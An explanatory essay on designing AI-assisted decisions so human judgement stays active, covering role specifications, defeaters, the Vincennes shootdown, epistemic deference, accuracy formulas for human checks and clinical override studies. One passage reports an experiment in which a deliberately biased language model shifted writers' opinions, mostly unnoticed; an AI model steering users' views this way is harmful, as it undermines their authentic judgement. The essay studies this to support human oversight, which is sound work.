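# Role specification and defeaters: designing AI-assisted decisions that keep human judgement active

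## The problem and the two design patterns

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system proposes or scores an option and a person then decides. Hospitals use such systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Employers use them to score recorded job interviews, and banks use them to score loan applicants. The person is supposed to judge the system's recommendation rather than simply pass it on, and two design patterns are meant to make this more likely. A role specification is a written statement of what the AI does, what the person does, who sees what and when, and who has the final say. A defeater is information that lowers the justification for believing a recommendation in a particular case, such as a notice that a patient resembles nobody in the system's training data. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) combines the two patterns in a proposal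 for protecting professionals' own judgement. The idea of designing for defeaters goes back to *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022).

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civil aircraft shared. Iran Air Flight 655 was heading for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's crew believed they were shooting at an F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

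The misidentification of Iran Air Flight 655 as an F-14 began with a radio signal. Warships interrogate aircraft electronically, and a transponder on the aircraft answers in one of several modes, some of them military. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the sequence from the ship's data tapes. The crew member responsible for identification had set his equipment to listen for replies at the distance of Bandar Abbas. That setting, the range gate, did not move with the aircraft he had selected, and he left it in place for almost ninety seconds while the airliner flew towards him. He announced an F-14, and the investigators concluded that the reply he received could have come from a military aircraft on the ground instead of the airliner.

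The ship had information on board that counted against this. The flight schedule listed Flight 655. The plane was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, and the ship's radar recorded the whole climb. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp class both facts as rebutting defeaters, meaning independent evidence that the conclusion is wrong. A message that the forgotten range gate still pointed at Bandar Abbas would have been an undercutting defeater, because it would have shown that the identification equipment was unreliable in this case without showing what the plane was.

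None of this affected the decision. A sailor checked the schedule and reported no such flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the U.S. Navy, blames the darkness in the command centre, the change of time zone between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. The large displays that the captain and his senior officers watched did not show the altitude, which appeared only on the readouts of individual consoles. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe these as screens on the other side of the room. The official record is more critical of the crew. General George Crist, who headed the regional command and endorsed the investigation with comments, pointed out that the captain's adviser on air threats had a readout directly in front of him. The adviser did not look at it because a colleague he trusted was calling out, more and more loudly, that the plane was descending.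 Another officer had jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, but the engagement continued. A defeater can therefore be displayed nearby, or even spoken aloud, without changing the decision.

Why crew members thought the plane was descending is still disputed. The investigators suspected that, under stress, they unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. Cox's explanation, which is absent from the 1988 findings, is that the captain asked about the airliner's old track number after the computer had given it a new one, and the old number now belonged to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. If Cox is right, the crew lacked another undercutting defeater, a notice that the number had been reassigned.

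It is also uncertain how much the defeaters would have mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that without the F-14 label the plane would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have treated it the same way. Crist thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". The investigators believed that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, had tracked the plane correctly, and the Navy left identifying aircraft types to what Crowe called "human judgment". Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, describes a crew that decided against a stream of contrary evidence from its own electronics. The case is therefore a good example of correcting information that is in a system but has no effect on what people do, rather than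 of people obeying a wrong recommendation.

Deference to a machine did occur in this incident, but on a different ship. The commander of the frigate USS Sides, which had less advanced equipment than the Vincennes, independently and correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not transmit that assessment because he assumed that the radar on the Vincennes gave a better picture than his own.

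Rochlin objected that the Navy had asked whether the captain acted reasonably on the information he was given, when it should have asked how that information came to be so wrong. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the cause further back, to a procurement process in which operators give feedback only when it is too late to change the design. Ding argues that software developed this way "set end-users up to fail". Even the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, which recommended no discipline, recommended changes to the equipment. One was an option to show altitude on the large display, which would put a rebutting defeater in front of the people deciding. Another was a range gate that follows the selected aircraft, which would remove the fault and the need for a warning.

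### Dependence, reliance and override

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp trace such failures to epistemic dependence, which occurs when a user can hardly check a system's output by other means. Dependence comes in degrees and has less to do with the system's inner workings than one might expect. If an algorithm chooses between two answers by flipping a coin, a user can understand it completely and still depend on it if they have no other information. A heavy workload can also make users dependent. Recruiters who use HireVue, a product that scores recorded interviews, could in principle watch the recordings and form their own view, but their employers give them too little time per candidate to make this realistic.

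Experience with a system only partly solves this problem. Users who learn how past decisions turned out may get a fair sense of how often the system is right overall, but that gives them little help in judging whether it is right in a particular case. Recruiters often lack even this overall sense, because they never find out about the good candidates the system rejected.

Users over-rely on an AI when they follow its wrong recommendations and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. An override, a person's decision to depart from a recommendation, can therefore be good or bad, and a high override rate may mean that users are alert or merely stubborn. Designers want users to override only the wrong recommendations, and defeaters are meant to help them do this.

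In the recruiter's case, a notice that the score is less reliable for a minority to which the candidate belongs would undercut it. An exceptionally good reference would rebut it. Buijsman and colleagues take a clinical example from NarxCare, an American system that estimates from a patient's history of medication purchases whether a request for opioids signals addiction. The history can include painkillers that the patient bought for a pet. A veterinary prescription, or the patient's own explanation, then defeats the score, though the system itself cannot process either. In the terms used so far this is mainly an undercutting defeater: it takes away the ground for suspicion without proving that the patient is free of addiction. (Readers who go to the 2025 paper should know that its labels differ. It uses "undermining" for doubts about the system's reliability and "undercutting" for evidence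 in favour of another conclusion.)

### The argument from missing signals

Buijsman and colleagues want to protect autonomy, the ability to decide and act on values that are one's own. They divide it into competence, the capacity to make informed judgements, and authenticity, which requires that the values behind those judgements belong to the person. They apply both to one field of skill at a time and call this domain-specific autonomy. A doctor might lose it in prescribing and keep it in the rest of life. They do not treat every such loss as a harm. Calculators have weakened mental arithmetic, but few people mind because calculators hardly ever fail and a serious failure is easy to notice. They are concerned about people losing the ability to make decisions and losing control over their values.

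The argument starts from the observation that skilled people use a tool fluently until something seems off, then stop and examine it. A radiologist knows what happens to an MRI scan when the patient fails to hold a breath, and pauses the scan. Pilots learn what each indicator light means and what to do when it comes on. Signals like these inform metacognition, a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking, which works largely through feelings of doubt or ease. Without such signals, people continue to feel at ease when they should not.

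In most set-ups, AI systems offer few such signals. Developers know in general how the systems fail. A model becomes less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, and it may have picked up on accidental patterns, as when image classifiers mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas. But a user looking at a single output usually can't tell whether either problem affects it. Confidence scores are not a safe substitute, because small changes to an input can make a model's output badly wrong without lowering its score. Buijsman and colleagues also doubt the current methods of explaining a model's output. In the evaluations they cite, users who saw explanations became no better at rejecting wrong outputs or accepting right ones.

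Users then have only the system's general reputation to go on, and some rely on the system too much and others too little. On this argument, reliance also weakens their skill and confidence over time, so the person who is supposed to catch the errors gets steadily worse at it.

Authenticity is at risk in another way. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change in someone's values can count as their own only if they are able to notice it. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a language model that the researchers had biased towards one side. Afterwards, the participants' own stated opinions leaned towards that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and only 30% when it did not.

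Experiments have found that users misjudge when to rely on AI, but the claim that missing failure signals are the cause is an inference from the comparison with scanners and cockpits. Other causes, such as time pressure, could produce the same behaviour, and the adviser on the Vincennes had his signal in front of him. If the inference is wrong or only partly right, supplying the signals will help less than the argument implies.

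To make failures visible, Buijsman and colleagues would have the system show users defeaters, such as a warning that a case is an outlier. Wherever possible, they would give people a task of their own instead of having them correct the AI's answer to the same question. Where the work has to be shared, they recommend that people regularly do it without the AI, much as pilots and doctors train to keep up their skills. To guard against unnoticed shifts in values, they recommend "positive friction" (deliberate interruptions that prompt reflection) and systems that adapt to the user's values.

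Little is known about how well these measures work, as *Role specification and defeaters* acknowledges. It says of defeaters that "empirical evidence is still wanting", but expects them to help because their whole purpose is to show when a system might fail. That is a weak reason, since an alarm that staff have learned to ignore has the same purpose. The paper identifies no results on whether AI-specific training helps, and it calls for more work on friction. The advice about roles has more evidence behind it, including a study of breast-cancer screening.

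### A person in the loop

Having a human make the final decision does not by itself remove this worry, because adding people to a chain of decision adds judgement only if at least some of them form a view on grounds of their own. Many people were in the command centre of the Vincennes, but the captain relied on his adviser, who relied on the man calling out altitudes. "I had no reason to doubt them", the adviser said afterwards.

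Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's other military case shows what that takes. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported, at its highest level of certainty, that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to pass the alert on, reported a malfunction instead. His reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles was a rebutting defeater, and his distrust of the system was an undercutting one. Sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds had set off the alarm. Petrov and the captain of the Vincennes were both "in the loop" in the same formal sense, but Petrov had more time. He had up to 25 minutes before a missile could strike and used about five of them. The captain, by Crist's reckoning, had less than one minute for the actual decision, during a gun battle.

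Even when doctors have time to think, the form of the advice can interfere with their judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) consider "decision support" a misnomer for most medical AI. Such a system typically gives the doctor a finished conclusion, which competes with the doctor's own. Doctors are already prone to anchoring (sticking to a first impression) and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis before considering all the evidence), and a ready-made answer could plausibly worsen both. On this view, the human-in-the-loop procedure only seems to combine human and machine judgement. Sokol and colleagues present an argument rather than trial results, but it identifies a choice that a role specification has to settle: whether the doctor sees the system's answer before or after forming one.

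The person may also be formally free to disagree but risk punishment for doing so. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises are labelled overprescribers, risk their medical licence and may face prosecution. Buijsman and colleagues treat this as a harm to autonomy that comes from the surrounding institution and that better on-screen warnings would not remove. A doctor can have the veterinary prescription in front of her, understand that the score is wrong, and still have strong reasons to follow it. A role specification that gives her the final say misdescribes her job as long as another rule punishes her for using it.

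## When a human check improves an AI-assisted decision

Giving a person the final say over an AI's recommendation often doesn't improve the decision. If a system is right more often than the doctor who reviews it, the review helps only if the doctor can tell which recommendations are wrong. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a meta-analysis of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together decided worse than the better of the two did alone, though combining them brought gains where the AI did not outperform people. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people typically do better with AI help than without it. Whether a combination counts as a success therefore depends on whether one compares it with the person or with the AI.

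### The case for full deference

Philosophers have long discussed the similar problem of what a layperson should do with an expert's opinion. Preemptionism is the view that the opinion should replace the layperson's own reasons instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski defended it in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), on the model of Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and allowed that the authority might be an object rather than a person. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) formulates a version for AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some field, but argues against it.

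The main support for preemptionism is the track-record argument. If a source is right more often than its user, the user's best policy is to copy it, because a user who defers only partly will sometimes replace a better judgement with a worse one. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, reconstructs a stricter argument by Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. Suppose a doctor is 90% confident of a diagnosis, and the patient gives extra weight to a symptom the doctor has already considered. The patient's confidence then moves away from 90%, to a figure the patient has reason to think less accurate. Jennifer Lackey replied that a layperson could follow the expert except when sure that the expert is wrong. But laypeople are often sure and mistaken, so their certainty is a poor guide to the expert's errors.

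Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, accepts that an expert's judgement can seem absurd to a layperson without giving the layperson good reason to reject it. For example, if someone lengthened a rope around the equator by 12 metres, it would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess close to zero. Laypeople may still reject a judgement for reasons from outside the expert's field. Jäger's handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (2022) gives three examples: other experts disagree, the claim contains a logical mistake, or it has false implications for another discipline. Jäger also requires an authority to be substantially more reliable than the layperson, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

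Lange thinks the standard objections to preemptionism are stronger when the authority is an AI. An expert may have missed something that a layperson knows, and when an opaque system has a good record, users are more likely to assume it has already considered their information. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority, and an AI shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that reveals a bad human expert. Finally, a doctor who gives up her own reasons in favour of an AI's unexplained verdict gets no reasons in return. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises the related objection that a user who already agrees with the authority would have to give up good reasons for a belief and hold it only because the authority does.

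Of these objections, the one about missed information best shows that deferring to a generally better system can produce a wrong answer in a particular case. The loss of understanding is a drawback even when the system is right.

### Lange's alternative

On Lange's "total evidence" view, a recommendation is a weighty reason that the user combines with other reasons. Lange turns this into a rule for practice. The user withholds or revisits deference if

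- the question lies outside the system's validated domain,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Under the rule, the user defers to the AI unless a defeater is present. Domain mismatch and evidence of bias are undercutting defeaters, while a conflicting authority is usually a rebutting one. New evidence, such as the veterinary prescription in the NarxCare case, can be either.

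The word "otherwise" fits badly with the theory. Suppose a radiologist and a well-validated system examine the same scan, and she sees a fracture but the system reports none. The scan is within the system's domain, nobody has found a bias, no third party has looked, and she has no evidence that the system lacked. She must therefore defer under the rule, and her own reading counts for nothing. She could claim to be the comparably reliable person who disagrees, but Lange's rule is for systems in a substantially better position than the user, so if she were comparably reliable, it would not apply to her at all. Lange could answer that the radiologist's reading keeps some weight, though too little to change the decision, but a reason that can never change a yes-or-no decision has no practical weight.

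In ordinary cases, the rule comes close to the view Lange rejects. Hexsel defends a "defeatist" preemptionism, in which an expert's opinion screens off a layperson's evidence within the expert's field unless the layperson has reason to believe the expert ignored that evidence. This exception is nearly the same as Lange's condition about new evidence. The rule still preserves the search for defeaters, which Lange argues keeps experts in practice and provides a reason for human control that doesn't depend on ethics. But looking for evidence that a system lacked is a different skill from reading a scan, and a radiologist could stay good at finding such evidence while losing the ability to read scans.

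Lange concedes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. When a system is only somewhat better than its user, whether a human check helps depends on how well the user spots the system's errors, which can be measured.

### The accuracy of an advised person

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. A person forms a view, sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. Let pH be the person's accuracy without help and pAI the accuracy of the AI. Two rates describe what the person does when the AI contradicts the first view. The hit rate, HR, is the share of correct recommendations that the person then adopts. The false alarm rate, FAR, is the share of wrong recommendations that the person then adopts. If the person never changes an answer that the AI confirms, and if the two make their errors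 independently, then

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

The terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and keeps their own answer, and where only the AI is right and the person accepts its answer.

The AI alone is right in a share pAI of cases, which equals pH·pAI + (1 − pH)pAI. Subtracting this from the formula shows that the advised person beats the AI only if

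pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) > (1 − pH)pAI(1 − HR)

A human check improves an AI-assisted decision only if the person corrects the AI's errors more often than they replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

In an invented example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time is advised by an AI that is right 85% of the time. She switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only it is right (a hit rate of 0.6) and in half of the cases where only she is right (a false alarm rate of 0.5). Out of 1,000 patients, both are right on 680. Only the doctor is right on another 120, and she keeps her answer on 60 of them. Only the AI is right on 170, and she switches to its answer on 102. Together they make 842 correct decisions, compared with 800 for the doctor alone and 850 for the AI alone. The advice helped the doctor, but her check made the decisions slightly less accurate than the AI's alone, because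 she corrected 60 of its errors and introduced 68 of her own.

Expressed in odds, the condition is that the AI's odds of being right must be lower than the person's odds multiplied by (1 − FAR)/(1 − HR). For this doctor that is 4 × 1.25 = 5, so she improves on any AI that is less than 83.3% accurate. If the AI improved to 95%, its odds would be 19 to 1. Even if she then adopted only a fifth of the wrong recommendations that contradicted her, she would have to adopt more than 83% of the correct ones that did so to be more accurate than the AI. The same behaviour that improves on a mediocre system therefore lowers the accuracy of a very good one. This condition makes the track-record argument exact, but it also shows that the argument fails when the person's overrides are selective enough, because following the AI only some of the time is then better than copying it.

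### Independent answers and a tiebreak

Berger and colleagues compare this arrangement with one they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person settles the matter. When all errors are independent and both people are equally accurate,

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)pH + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

With the same doctor and AI, this arrangement gives 680 + 96 + 136 = 912 correct decisions out of 1,000, but requires consulting a second doctor about 290 patients. The doctors need to be good at the medical question, but nobody has to judge the AI's advice. The arrangement is more accurate than the AI alone only while the AI's odds of being right are below the square of a doctor's odds. For doctors who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy.

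Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions about subjects that included skin cancer, lesions seen in colonoscopies, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people advised by AI in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Where the AI also explained its answers, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so their tiebreaks were of little use.

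Berger and colleagues paired answers that people had given alone, so nobody in these experiments worked as a tiebreaker. A second doctor in a hospital would probably know that the case was disputed, and might judge it differently for that reason.

The tree did better mainly because the advised people were reluctant to change their minds. When a recommendation contradicted them, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct (the hit rate, HR) and 20% of the time if it was wrong (the false alarm rate, FAR). Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate poor discrimination between good and bad advice from a general tendency to refuse advice. The method converts each rate into a position z on the normal curve. The difference z(HR) − z(FAR) measures discrimination, and zero means people can't tell good advice from bad. The average rates give a difference of about 0.43. They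 also show a strong general tendency to refuse advice, which led to many errors because the AI was right 77% of the time.

Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where it was right but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The tree therefore gains accuracy by following the AI more often, but catches fewer of the AI's errors. Where those errors are much more harmful than others, advice may still be safer.

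The published averages also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone. The AI contradicted the first person correctly in 21% of all cases and wrongly in 13%. The disputed cases that the tree decided correctly made up about 0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13 = 21% of all cases, the same as for the AI alone, compared with about 17.5% for advised people. So on average the tree roughly matched the AI, though results varied between datasets. The second person added human approval of every decision, with little or no loss of accuracy.

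### Shared errors and shared evidence

If errors were independent, a tiebreaker would be equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. The gap between 71% and 47% shows that cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too. With these two rates in place of the assumed 80%, the invented hospital gets about 857 correct decisions instead of 912, only seven more than the AI alone. In the extreme case, where the doctors are wrong about every patient that the AI is wrong about, they can't correct any of its errors. Every override is then a mistake, and no arrangement can produce more than 850 correct decisions.

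A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), works out the cases in between. When people's answers closely track both each other's and the AI's, no tiebreak can beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people, and a more accurate AI does best alone. In practice, people's answers are more like each other's than like an AI's. This favours the tree over a human panel, because an AI can be a more useful second opinion than another person even if it is slightly less accurate.

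A human check that is independent of the AI's adds most when the condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent flags mean 83.1%. If both flags came from the same misleading shadow on an X-ray, the second would add almost nothing. People tend to overlook this kind of overlap. A doctor may note a worrying blood test, see a high AI risk score based on the same test, and feel twice as sure. Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect and build a model around it.

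In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from some of the clues in a common pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The effect of advice is the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. A person who treats the AI's estimate as independent counts the shared clues twice. Advice always improves the person's estimate if the overlap is below one half, but advice from a weak AI makes it worse if the overlap is above one half.

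The model's formulas can be used to calculate who does best as the AI improves. This example assumes that the person's clues are as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. With an overlap of 0.67, the person alone does best until the AI's precision (the inverse of the variance of its estimate) reaches 0.68 times the person's. Between 0.68 and 1.10 times, the person advised by the AI does best. Above 1.10 times, the AI alone does best. If the overlap is above 0.75, the advised person does not do best at any level of AI precision.

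Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform people assisted by AI if AI improves and people's use of it does not. The second condition matters because a person who combined the evidence correctly could always copy the AI, and so would never do worse than it. The model also assumes that the overlap between the information used by people and by the system stays about the same as systems improve. That assumption fails if a system gets new kinds of data or people start attending to different things. To keep a human check useful, Amin and colleagues suggest training systems to predict what people miss, and training users or improving interfaces so that people stop double-counting the information they share with the system. A designer could also have the person gather evidence that the system cannot reach, such as by talking with the patient.

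### Good and bad overrides in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach the same condition without assuming independence. They define synergy as a final decision more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. "Human Correction" holds if the AI is wrong more often than right when the final decision sides with the person against it. "Algorithmic Correction" holds if the person is wrong more often than right when the final decision sides with the AI against them. The paper proves that, as long as nobody changes an answer on which the person and the AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction alone determines whether synergy occurs.

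They then examined seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Two studies used real AI systems (for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions) and five used simulated ones. The last two columns of the table count the cases in which a clinician's first answer differed from the AI's and the clinician kept their own answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Good overrides | Bad overrides |
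|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

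Synergy appeared in three studies, and in each the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI at the task. This agrees with Vaccaro's meta-analysis. *Beyond AI advice* reanalysed the same colorectal experiment, so its evidence overlaps with the evidence here. The large gain on spinal X-rays rests on only 288 decisions.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures relied on the AI too little. They accepted correct advice in only 16% to 41% of the cases where they needed it, and such under-reliance does more harm as the AI gets better. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But clinicians who were right at first held out against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time in these four studies, compared with 78% and 64% in the colitis and colorectal studies,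 where synergy occurred.

This suggests that more active judgement will not always make decisions more accurate. On those four tasks, encouraging the clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI in general would probably have made the results worse. They needed to be better at telling which of its answers to doubt.

### Reasons other than accuracy

All these calculations assume that each case has a right answer that somebody eventually learns, but many decisions have none. Turchi and colleagues mention urban planning and the allocation of healthcare resources, where people disagree about what the problem is. They also ask how well the problem a system solves matches the real one. A lender's model may predict default accurately, but the bank still has to decide how much risk to take on a customer who has just been ill. The person making that decision contributes a judgement about values, so it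 would be a mistake to measure them by how often they predict default correctly. The role specification should assign them that judgement rather than a second prediction.

Accountability is another reason to involve a human. As Berger and colleagues note, the law can hold a human expert responsible but not an algorithm, and the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. This justifies having a responsible person, but not necessarily having that person reconsider every recommendation after seeing it. In the invented hospital, that arrangement produces eight more errors per 1,000 patients than the AI alone. The hospital may accept this, but it should know how many errors the arrangement adds, which it can learn only by recording what doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer.

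Skill is harder to value because its benefit comes later. A check that slightly lowers accuracy today may be worth keeping if it keeps people able to notice when the system fails or is given unfamiliar cases. Independent answers should protect skill better than advice does, because people keep working without help, but Berger and colleagues could not test this because they reanalysed old answers. Doctors can also practise without affecting patients by recording their own diagnoses on a sample of cases and comparing them with the outcomes later, while the more accurate arrangement decides the treatment.

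## Writing the role specification

A role specification should begin with the reason for involving a person, because the rest of the design depends on it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons lawmakers might put a human into an automated decision. The person may be there to correct the system, to take over when it fails, to give reasons, to treat the people affected with dignity, or to bear responsibility. The person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system with its users.

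A loan officer who has to justify refusals needs the applicant's file and time to read it, while a nurse who has to take over when software fails needs regular practice without it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs none of these, so a specification that names no other purpose deserves suspicion. Policymakers' usual mistake is to add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness and overlook the new problems that the combination creates. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

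A human check can improve a bad system a great deal and still leave it bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, and an audit later found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. (The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the review itself may not explain the whole gap.)

### Splitting the decision into steps

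*Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for teams of domain experts, human-factors specialists and AI developers. The team first observes how people actually do the task, which may differ from what the manual describes. It divides the task into subtasks and records what each one is for, what people do, what they need to know and how they learn it. For each subtask, it then lists what an AI could do, separating functions that support the person from those that replace them, and writes down what would be left for the person. The team designs the interface only once that remaining role is acceptable, because a good interface can't make up for a role that people are unable to perform.

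The team rates each role as low, medium or high on two criteria. "Knowledge" measures how regularly people still use the expertise the subtask requires. "Learning" measures whether they gain experience, reflect on it and get to test their conclusions.

One illustration of the method is an invented heating and ventilation company that wants help preparing quotations. If an AI analyses data from past projects and derives the requirements for a new system, the planner only reviews the result and may eventually know too little to do so. This role therefore does badly on knowledge. In a better role, the planner writes down a hypothesis about each possible design, and the AI then lists evidence for and against it. This arrangement, known as evaluative AI, keeps the planner's expertise in use.

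In the finished design, the AI has no part in analysing project data. This protects the planners' skills, but it doesn't solve one of the problems that made the company want AI, which was that it had too much old project data for anyone to use. The AI could instead find similar past projects and leave the planner to work out the requirements. Zinsli and colleagues allow other criteria, and a hospital would have to add at least accuracy and delay.

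A bank could divide a loan decision into collecting documents, checking income, estimating the risk of default, deciding how much risk to accept, and explaining the outcome to the applicant. It could then have an AI estimate the risk of default and its own staff decide how much risk to accept.

### Steps that must stay human

In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) call a step a "non-delegable juncture" if the standard for doing it well is itself an exercise of human authority. A machine could not meet that standard, however capable it became.

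Their example is qualitative content analysis, a research method for sorting material such as interviews into categories. They identify three steps that cannot be delegated to an AI: deciding which concepts are relevant to the field, accepting or rejecting proposed categories, and discussing the finished categories with colleagues or the people studied. An AI may suggest a category, but the category is adequate only if researchers can defend it in argument.

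Software enforces these steps by checking a condition before it continues. The AI cannot consult the field's concepts until a person has signed the current version. A second AI, which shares no memory with the one that helped develop the categories, cannot apply them until someone has documented their validation. These checkpoints block the software, unlike a hard stop, which blocks the person. Their advantage is that the human step takes place even if nobody is watching the AI closely.

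In medicine, fewer steps meet the definition than many doctors would expect. Diagnosis can be delegated in this sense, because whether a patient has sepsis is a fact about the patient, and a machine that detects it reliably has done that step well. But someone still has to decide how many false alarms a ward should accept to catch one more case, and whether a dying patient would want intensive treatment. The authority of those answers comes from the people who give them.

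A hospital may still have good reasons to leave diagnosis to people, such as accuracy, skill or legal responsibility. It should record these separately, because the accuracy reason can stop applying as systems improve, while Lehle and Kaesmayr's reason would not. Lehle and Kaesmayr's checkpoints guarantee only that a person has acted, since a tired doctor can sign a document as thoughtlessly as she can dismiss an alert. They have not tested how the design affects people's work.

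### Joint and independent tasks

In a joint task, the person and the AI work on the same question, and the person corrects the AI's answer. In an independent task, they either work without seeing each other's answers or handle different parts of the task. Buijsman and colleagues prefer independent tasks, partly because people who correct a system have to stay alert for failures that are rare and hard to see. They cite a breast-cancer screening study in which one radiologist and one AI read each mammogram separately, and either could refer the patient for further tests. The radiologist worked much as she would have without an AI.

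Another of their examples fits the distinction less well. Some driver-support systems change the pressure in the accelerator and nudge the steering wheel to guide the driver towards the speed and direction the AI has calculated. Buijsman and colleagues group this with the screening study because the driver still does all the driving. However, the driver and the system act on the same wheel at the same time, and the driver constantly feels the system's answer. In both examples, the person must produce an answer and can't just approve one. A specification can require this even when it can't separate the person's work from the AI's.

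Joint tasks take fewer resources, and sometimes there is no practical alternative. For example, a programmer and a language model usually have to work on the same code. Joint tasks are easiest to defend when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If an AI finds the one line in a 300-page medical record that mentions an allergy, the doctor can confirm it by reading the line, but she can't confirm a risk score that way.

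Independent answers require a rule for disagreements, and the rule determines which errors become more common. If either reader can refer a patient, the clinic finds more disease but also sends more healthy people for tests. If both must agree, it sends fewer healthy people for tests but misses more disease. Having a third reader settle disagreements avoids choosing between these rules but takes up another person's time.

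### Roles for the AI

The table describes six roles an AI can have. A single system may have different roles in different steps.

| Role | What the AI does | What the person does | In its favour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Proposes an answer before the person decides | Accepts, changes or rejects it | Fast, and makes full use of an accurate system | The answer anchors the person |
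| Analyser | Supplies measurements or evidence without a conclusion | Draws the conclusion | The person keeps practising judgement | A one-sided selection of evidence steers the person |
| Devil's advocate | Argues against the person's provisional answer | Defends or revises it | Counters premature closure | It also attacks right answers, so people may start to ignore it |
| Second reader | Answers separately | Answers separately | Disagreements reveal possible errors | Costs a full human reading |
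| Triage | Sorts cases by urgency, or sets some aside | Decides the cases that arrive | Saves a lot of labour | Nobody notices errors among the cases set aside |
| Check after the decision | Raises an alert if the person's decision conflicts with its own result | Decides first and reconsiders after an alert | Protects the first judgement and interrupts rarely | People may take silence for approval |

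Only the recommender role creates a joint task in the sense used here. As devil's advocate or later check, the AI works on the same question as the person but challenges the person's answer.

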